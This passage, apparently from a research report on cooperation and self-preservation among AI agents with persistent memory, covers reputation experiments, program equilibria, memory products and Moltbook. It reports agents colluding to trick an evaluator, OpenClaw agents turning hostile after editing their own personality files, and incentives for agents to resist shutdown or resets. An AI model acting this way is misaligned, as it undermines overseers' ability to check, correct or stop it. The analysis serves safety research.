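Two other experiments found that reputation greatly helps cooperation. In Zhu and colleagues' helping game, recipients could send the whole group a message about the donor, whether or not the donor had helped them. The message took one of five tones, from praise to criticism. The table shows how often agents helped in a game with no known end.

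| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip also worked despite some lying. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that never helped but praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars because they compared the messages with their own experience. But when the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip. Gossip removes the need to meet the same partner again, but the agent still needs future interactions in which its reputation matters.

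*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, updated its view of its own reputation, and decided whether to stay in contact. In a prisoner's dilemma with the buyer's and supplier's payoffs, agents cooperated 93 per cent of the time with this system and 9 per cent without it. In an investment game, 98 per cent of deals succeeded with the system and 17 per cent without it.

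Gossip contributed little here. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 93 to 90 per cent when Ren and colleagues removed only the gossip, but to 46 per cent when they kept the gossip and removed the reputations. About 90 per cent of the gossip was positive in the one scenario where they measured this, which limits its value as a warning.

The three experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results:

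- *CoopEval* showed players a bare list of moves. In the other two experiments, agents received or wrote judgements about conduct.
- Ren's agents could drop bad partners, and some of them started out with a preference for the common good. Players in *CoopEval* had to take whichever partner the computer assigned.
- Zhu's default discount factor was 0.99, while the continuation probability in *CoopEval* was usually 0.8.

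Some evidence suggests that the judgements matter. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had agreed on what the numbers meant. Even with that agreement, several models did worse than with full messages. By contrast, extra raw history in *CoopEval* lowered the average score. An easy way to test this explanation would be to add one sentence of judgement to each record in *CoopEval* and change nothing else.

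### Programs that can read each other

Two programs can cooperate in a single round without a third party if each can read the other's code first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) traces the general theory to work by Tennenholtz in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program receives the other's code as input.

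The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If the operators of the buyer and the supplier both submit it, each side gets 3 points. An operator that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that the idea is older than the general theory, with versions dating from 1984 and 1988. The program is fragile, because one extra space in either copy makes both defect.

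A more robust program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Nobody can exploit this program, since it never cooperates with a defector. Its behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious, because each copy seems to need the other's decision before it can make its own.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the circularity. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the theorem implies that the system can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find that proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The theorem therefore implies that the statement has a proof, and the copies find it and cooperate as long as the maximum proof length is large enough.

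*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a third kind of program, which simulates its opponent. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 20 steps on average, always with a cooperative move that every program in the chain then copies. A program that always defects earns only 1.2 points on average against this one. The method resembles tit-for-tat, with simulations in place of earlier rounds.

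Language models are much harder to inspect. A supplier with a copy of the buyer's weights still couldn't prove what the buyer would do. The supplier would also need the buyer's instructions and notes, and some assurance that the buyer uses all of these. An agent that starts afresh each time is easier to inspect than one with a year of private notes.

Agents may need only partial information about each other to cooperate. In prisoner's dilemma simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, agents that knew more about each other's programs cooperated more, both in equilibrium and after selection for higher payoffs. The researchers treat this as a danger because an AI system could cooperate with the system meant to check its work. They suggest that designers should control how much such agents can learn about each other.

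They also cite reports of recent incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Removing an agent's stake in its own survival evidently isn't enough to prevent collusion.

### Reputation that belongs to a firm

Customers still trust a company when its employees come and go. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that an organisation without an end date can get more cooperation from its members, even though each member stays for a limited time.

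For example, suppose each agent works for two days, first as a junior and then as a senior. A junior can do a chore that loses it 2 points and gives the senior 5. Seniors do no chores, since they are about to leave. Juniors help every senior except those who shirked as juniors, and refusing to help a shirker does not count as shirking. A junior that helps therefore loses 2 points today and gains 5 tomorrow, which is worthwhile if its δ is at least 0.4. Everyone knows when each agent will leave, but cooperation does not unravel backward from a last round, because another junior always arrives. The example also fits Cremer's conclusion that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks.

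*Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proved a folk theorem for such organisations. Their members can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if they live and overlap for long enough. New members also have to learn what happened before they arrived. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) studied this problem, which a company that runs AI agents can solve by giving each new agent the ledger.

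The juniors in this example still care about tomorrow. The economist David Kreps suggested in 1990 that a firm's name could give even an owner who cares only about today a reason to cooperate, because an owner who leaves can sell it. Suppose that a series of owners each hold the buyer's account for one order, and that suppliers use grim trigger against the account. At δ = 0.9, a clean account is worth 30 points to its next owner, and one with a recorded fraud is worth 10. An owner who pays in full gets 3 points from the order and 27 from the sale, which is discounted because it comes a round later, for a total of 30. An owner who cheats gets 5 and 9, for a total of 14. A long-lived buyer faces the same totals.

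A serious drawback of selling names is that bad sellers can buy good ones. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modeled a market where customers can't see that a name has been sold, and found no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. A later model, in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, which gives sellers a reason to protect it. But Filipovich (2000) showed that in several model economies, trading names doesn't improve the outcome and can make it worse. A supplier should therefore be wary of a clean account if its owner could have bought it recently.

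A firm that keeps its account and replaces only its agents avoids this problem. It can start a new buyer agent for each order, let the agent read the ledger, and end the run when the order is complete. The firm holds the memory and the recognisable identity, and it will still be trading next year, so the agent needs no goal beyond the current order.

The firm then has to make the buyer act on the firm's incentive to be honest. It can choose a model that follows instructions, tell the model to pay in full, and check each payment. Since a single fraud would leave the firm with 14 points instead of 30, it should be willing to spend up to 16 points to prevent one. This approach fails if the firm can't control its agents, or if it plans to close next month and so has no future business to protect.

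### Where the incentive to survive may move

Each of these arrangements relies on something other than a long-lived agent, and in most of them that something has to last.

| Source of cooperation | What it requires | What has to outlast the order |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Enforcement, by a court, a deposit or a payment system | The enforcer |
| Mediator | A third party that both sides trust to follow its rule | The mediator, if it is to serve others |
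| Readable programs | Code that each side can read, and proof that this code is what runs | Nothing |
| Firm's reputation | A principal that others can identify and hold responsible | The firm and its record |

A successful mediator could have more to lose from shutdown than the traders it serves. It raises the joint payoff of the buyer and the supplier from 2 points a round to 6, so they would pay up to 4 points a round for it. If it charged that much and valued the income at δ = 0.9, shutting down would lose it 36 points per pair, compared with 27 for the long-lived buyer, and it might serve a thousand pairs. The mediator therefore should not be a patient agent. In *CoopEval*, it was a list that gave one move for each number of players who delegated, so it had no goals, although the company that runs a mediator may still fight to stay in business.

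The same is true of the firm with the fresh buyers. If an overseer stops one buyer, the firm loses at most one order and can start another buyer. But if a regulator stops all of them, the firm loses its whole trade with the supplier, so it has a strong reason to object. A court can still fine the firm or order it to comply, because it has owners, assets and an address.

That advantage disappears if an AI agent with long-term goals runs the firm. It also weakens if the short-lived buyers adopt the firm's future as a goal, because that again gives them a reason to resist shutdown. It is safer to tell the buyer only to pay the current invoice in full, without asking it to care about the firm's reasons.

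## Agents deployed with lasting memory

A company that wants a purchasing agent that keeps records of its transactions no longer has to build one. The large AI companies offer assistants that remember their users, developers can attach a folder of notes to a work agent, and personal agents run on a schedule to sort mail or track a flight. The survey *Always-On Agents* applies its title to any agent whose records from earlier sessions affect what it does now, even if it is switched off most of the time.

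| Product | What it keeps between sessions | What usually starts the next run |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, connected apps | A message from the user |
| Claude | Short files on separate topics, past chats | A message or task from the user |
| Claude Managed Agents | Text files in "memory stores" | The developer's software |
| OpenClaw | Text files on the owner's computer or server | A message, a schedule or a regular "heartbeat" |
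| Gemini Spark | Tasks, schedules, files, browser sign-ins | A request, a set time or an event |

ChatGPT and Claude are assistants for the general public. Claude uses the same memory in ordinary chat and in Cowork, which carries out longer office tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default for individual users but leaves out subjects such as health and politics unless the user opts in.

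Anthropic's *Using agent memory* states that in Managed Agents, a service for developers, each session starts with an empty context unless the developer attaches a memory store. The developer therefore decides whether the agent remembers anything from its earlier sessions. The agent sees a store as an ordinary folder. A session can have up to eight stores, each with up to 10,000 memories.

OpenClaw is a personal agent that appeared in November 2025 and can run on several companies' models. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI the following February. Gemini Spark, Google's equivalent, runs on Google's servers. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) advertises that the agent keeps working when the user's laptop is closed.

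These products clearly extend an agent's memory, and the last two also let it act without a new request. It is less clear whether they lengthen its horizon. A user who asks Spark for a news digest every morning has set a task with no end date, but the model may treat each digest as a separate task.

### The life of one memory

Suppose the buyer runs on OpenClaw. On Tuesday, its owner tells it not to order from a certain supplier until he has inspected a faulty batch on Friday.

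In OpenClaw, the model decides what to write down. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what it saves to disk, normally in a file of notes for that day. Before the software replaces an overly long conversation with a summary, it runs a hidden turn that reminds the model to save anything important. Claude and ChatGPT also choose most of what they keep, though users can ask them to remember something. Companies set some limits too, and Claude won't save a government ID number even if the user asks.

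On Wednesday, a new session loads Tuesday's notes because OpenClaw includes the notes from today and yesterday. On Thursday it doesn't, so the buyer will find the instruction only if it searches for it, unless a scheduled job called "dreaming" has copied the note into MEMORY.md, the long-term file that loads at the start of each session. The job favours notes that the agent has looked up often, in answer to varied questions, and rejects those from untrusted sources. An instruction that matters for just three days could easily fail to qualify.

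The software and the model mostly control retrieval. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT looks for past information when it is likely to improve an answer. ChatGPT may list its sources below the answer, but the list can be incomplete, so the user can't always tell which memory influenced the answer.

On Friday the batch turns out to be fine, and the owner wants to correct the note. In Claude, he could edit one topic file, and the change would apply to every later conversation. In Managed Agents, the developer could also see which session wrote the original, because the service saves a new version after every change.

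In OpenClaw, the owner can correct a note by editing its file in a text editor, but a correction to MEMORY.md can trigger a safeguard against tampering. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes how the software stores a fingerprint of the file each time the agent writes to it. The owner's edit changes the file without updating the fingerprint. When the agent next writes there, the software finds the mismatch, marks the file as untrusted and stops loading it automatically. The agent can then be without its long-term memory until the owner notices the warning in the log.

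Deletion is the hardest step, because a single fact can be stored in several places. To remove a fact from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file that repeats it, and OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* warns that deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories Claude drew from it. OpenClaw has a "forget" command that removes the entries it can trace to a chosen session and stops later jobs from restoring them. The command doesn't remove the original transcript, paraphrases that weren't tracked or copies held by other agents.

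Owners and developers therefore have the final say over stored text, but the model decides much of what goes into it. This matters for self-preservation because an agent could leave instructions for its later sessions. In Managed Agents, a developer can prevent this by making a store read-only, so that the file system rejects the agent's writes. Research has paid less attention to such controls. *Always-On Agents* examined 435 works and found more on building up and retrieving stored information than on governing, repairing or giving it up.

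### Persistent agents at work and in trade

Agents with lasting memory already work together inside companies. In Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, several agents can share a memory store, so one can learn from another's mistakes. In *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese company Rakuten reports 97 per cent fewer first-pass errors and 27 per cent lower costs, and Wisedocs reports that it verifies documents 30 per cent faster.

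These are customers' own figures from a product announcement that doesn't explain what they compared. We can also learn little from them about the prisoner's dilemma, because agents that work for the same company have no obvious reason to cheat each other. But if the figures are roughly right, they support one assumption about the self-preservation side of the trade-off, that an agent loses something useful when it loses its notes.

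*Diagon* (2026) reports an experiment on trade between agents with separate interests, run in a test market rather than a real one. Agents could post jobs or do them for pay, and a poster could underpay for the finished work. Nobody assigned fixed roles or partners, but some agents came to specialise in posting jobs and others in doing them. Pairs also traded in both directions far more often than expected by chance.

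Agents with better payment records ended up richer. Reputation theory predicts this, but the causation could run the other way, since a rich agent can more easily afford to pay in full. Underpayment also persisted despite repeated trade. To test whether agents paid because they expected to trade again, the experimenters would have to hide payment histories or announce the last round, and see whether agents underpaid more.

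### Moltbook

The largest public gathering of persistent agents is Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents only, which opened on 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Meta bought the site in March.

It was never clear how many of the posts came from agents acting on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts controlling the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Journalists found that people could post as any agent through an unsecured database.

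Li tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous activity from human-influenced activity. OpenClaw agents on the site wake at regular intervals, typically four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. He classed accounts with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

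The lower threshold probably misses many autonomous agents. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random half the time would score about 0.71, and it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to score below 0.5. The upper threshold is better founded, because skipping wake-ups at random cannot push the score above 1. However, an outage can push an autonomous agent's score above 1. The site went offline for 44 hours during the fortnight Li studied. An agent that posted every four hours except for one 48-hour gap would score about 1.1, so it would count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the gap.

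Li also used the outage as his main check on the method. The site had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This is consistent with people actively running those accounts. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9 per cent in the burst of posts after the restart, which is hard to reconcile with the 87.7 per cent figure unless the agents with regular timing followed soon after.

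Other studies support the general conclusion without relying on timing. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, tone and posting rules. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. That rate suggests automation, but the study did not confirm that the accounts it examined were non-human.

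Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, tested the influence of these files directly. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five of the agents used the same Gemini model and differed only in SOUL.md, their personality file. The one told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, and the one told to explain things averaged 261. Changing the model had a smaller effect, with averages ranging from 96 to 216 words across the four other models tested. The comparison somewhat favours the personality file, because the agents' regular prompt told them to follow it. Changing the agents' operating rules, which included their memory settings, also had a smaller effect than changing the personality file. The study measured length, style and choice of topic, but not whether the agents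 treated each other well.

The agents showed little sign of the repeated dealings on which reciprocity depends. In Li's data, 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post and not to another comment. When one autonomous agent commented on another's post, the second almost never commented on the first's posts in return, and the rate of such exchanges was 23 times lower than in human social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise found that early activity was closer to many agents posting in parallel than to sustained conversation.

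Moltbook is poor evidence for or against cooperation among persistent agents. Most agents there had a name and a memory file, but the site gave them few reasons to seek the same partner again. An agent that ignored a comment lost nothing, whereas the buyer in a market would lose orders.

### Talk of survival and acts of survival

An agent can write about its own death without trying to prevent it. Moltbook had a lot of such writing, and Li traced six of the site's most famous themes to the accounts that started them. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one grew out of the site's suggestions to agents, and one was mixed. Even an autonomous agent might have written about survival because its owner had put the subject in its personality file.

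The outage shows how little these agents controlled their own operation. Three-quarters of the accounts that Li had first classed as autonomous disappeared from the later data. They couldn't log in again without their owners, so their disappearance isn't evidence that they were content to stop. Even an agent with a name, a memory and a schedule can depend completely on an owner who may lose interest.

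Some ordinary product behaviour can look like resistance. When Spark is browsing the web, a user can press a stop button in the browser's side panel. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, this stops only the browsing. Spark then looks for another way to continue the task and may carry on in a browser on Google's servers. The user has to press a different button to cancel the task. Google designed it this way, presumably for convenience, so it is not a sign of a wish to survive, but the task may still continue after an overseer has tried to stop it with the wrong button.

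Changes that agents make to their own files are more worrying. Wilson and colleagues cite documented cases in which OpenClaw agents with permission to edit their own SOUL.md drifted in personality and became hostile. The researchers withheld this permission from all 13 of their own agents. These cases involve an agent's lasting character rather than its shutdown, but they matter for the same reason, which is that a change made in one session can affect every later one.

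In the incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face that Duclaux and colleagues cite, some of the agents ended their own runs to help others, which is evidence against self-preservation.

### Agents with memory and no task

Field incidents usually involve an agent with a job to finish, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent values its own continuation. Szeider (2025) studied agents without a job in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, running six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run. He told each agent in the prompt that it had no task and could do what it wanted. The agent could store and delete memories and message a human operator, and its last response in each cycle became a private note to itself in the next.

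The agents did one of three things:

- Seven invented projects. One of the o3 agents designed an algorithm based on how ants find food, wrote code for it and then looked for bugs.
- Four experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle, and got it wrong.
- Seven wrote philosophy about their own nature, including all three Claude Opus 4.1 agents.

All six agents that ran on OpenAI's models chose projects, so the choice seems to depend heavily on the model.

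No agent tried to continue beyond its session, asked for more abilities or complained about running in separate cycles. One of the Opus agents wrote about endings after the operator mentioned being mortal. It concluded that their exchange was finite and therefore more meaningful, but it didn't ask for more time.

This is mild evidence against a general drive to survive in the models of mid-2025. Szeider's set-up gave the agents no way to act outside the experiment, so at most they could have asked to keep running. Nobody threatened to shut them down, and they were told in the prompt that a new cycle would follow each response. The agents also ran for only ten cycles, so by the end each had at most a few dozen stored memories and no long-standing working relationships.

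A further test showed that a recorded past can change what a model reports about itself. Szeider gave each finished history to all six models and asked them to rate their own experience on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (like a person's). Grok 4 rated itself 1 after reading its own histories and 9.3 after reading those of Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 rated itself close to 1 after reading most histories, whichever model had written them. So if a persistent agent says it has come to value its existence, the operator should check whether another model given the same files would say the same.

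### Changing what an agent has to lose

Companies introduced most of their memory controls for privacy, accuracy or cost, but some of these controls also affect an agent's stake in continuing. The table shows which of the four components each control changes and what evidence there is of its effect.

| Measure | Component it changes | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory limits and resets | Memory | Tests of cooperation in games, none of shutdown |
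| Expiry dates | Memory, and the horizon if a task expires | Theory only |
| Permissions kept outside memory | None, but the agent can do less | Descriptions of the controls, not of their effect |
| Pausing instead of deleting | Operation | Theory only |
| Preserving a retired model's weights | The chance of operating again | Hypothetical choices |

A reset removes what the agent has learned, so it has less to lose from a later shutdown. In the earlier example, wiping the buyer's notes reduces what it would lose in a shutdown from 27 points to 18. But a buyer that expects the reset would sacrifice up to 9 points to keep its notes, so an operator trying to avoid a conflict over shutdown may create a smaller one over the reset. Regular resets from the start would avoid this, since the buyer would never build up much to protect.

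Limits on memory have other benefits. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports research in which agents performed worse when their memory grew without restriction, because old errors spread into new work. Long records can also make models less cooperative in repeated games. A limit of 10,000 memories is far too high to prevent either problem by itself.

Expiry dates are more selective. Suppose the buyer writes "do not trust this supplier" after a bad shipment. Without an expiry date, the note can accidentally turn into grim trigger. If the note expires after two orders and both sides defect until then, a supplier that cheats gains 2 points and then loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. This deters suppliers with a δ of at least 0.62, and an honest mistake no longer ends the relationship. A note that lasts for only one order would not deter any supplier that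 discounts the future.

Products handle the expiry of memories differently. OpenClaw recommends writing the date into any note that affects later actions, but the model must then notice it. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's memory stays current as time passes, so that it doesn't still treat next Saturday's birthday party as upcoming after the date has passed. For organisations that set a retention period for chats, Claude's memory can follow a firmer rule that deletes any entry nobody has updated within that period. An agent could prevent an entry's deletion by updating it, so this rule limits neglected memories better than ones the agent keeps updating.

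Separating memory from permissions leaves all four components unchanged. Suppose the buyer's notes record that its owner approved payments of up to £10,000 in March. If the payment system relies on those notes, the approval lasts as long as the text does, and an agent that can edit the text can raise its own limit. According to OpenClaw's documentation, memory "does not enforce policy", and owners should use approval settings and sandboxes, which restrict what the agent can reach. Spark asks for confirmation before certain actions, such as making a purchase or sending a message. In the joint model, controls like these make resisting shutdown harder without changing the agent's patience or its records, so they should do little harm to cooperation, though this is still a prediction.

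When a user turns Spark off, its schedules stop and Google deletes the sign-ins saved in its remote browser, but its tasks and files remain. When the user turns it on again, the paused tasks resume automatically. Because the agent keeps its work, this pause is close to the kind of shutdown that a patient agent has least reason to resist. Users can similarly pause Claude's memory, which keeps the stored topics but leaves them unused, or reset it, which permanently deletes them.

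Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its models goes further because it covers retired models. A stored model isn't running and may never run again, but preserving its weights keeps that possible. If a buyer cared only about its own later rounds and expected a one-in-ten chance of an immediate restart, the promise would reduce its loss from shutdown by just a tenth, from 27 points to about 24.

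The promise also covers only the weights of a persistent agent. The buyer's ledger, account and instructions belong to its owner, who may delete them as soon as the model is retired. Restarting from the weights alone would bring back the buyer without its memory, which would do little to reassure an agent like those Hao and Ho trained to identify with the running instance. To reassure such an agent, its operator would also have to save its files and unfinished session, and would need some track record of restarting agents.
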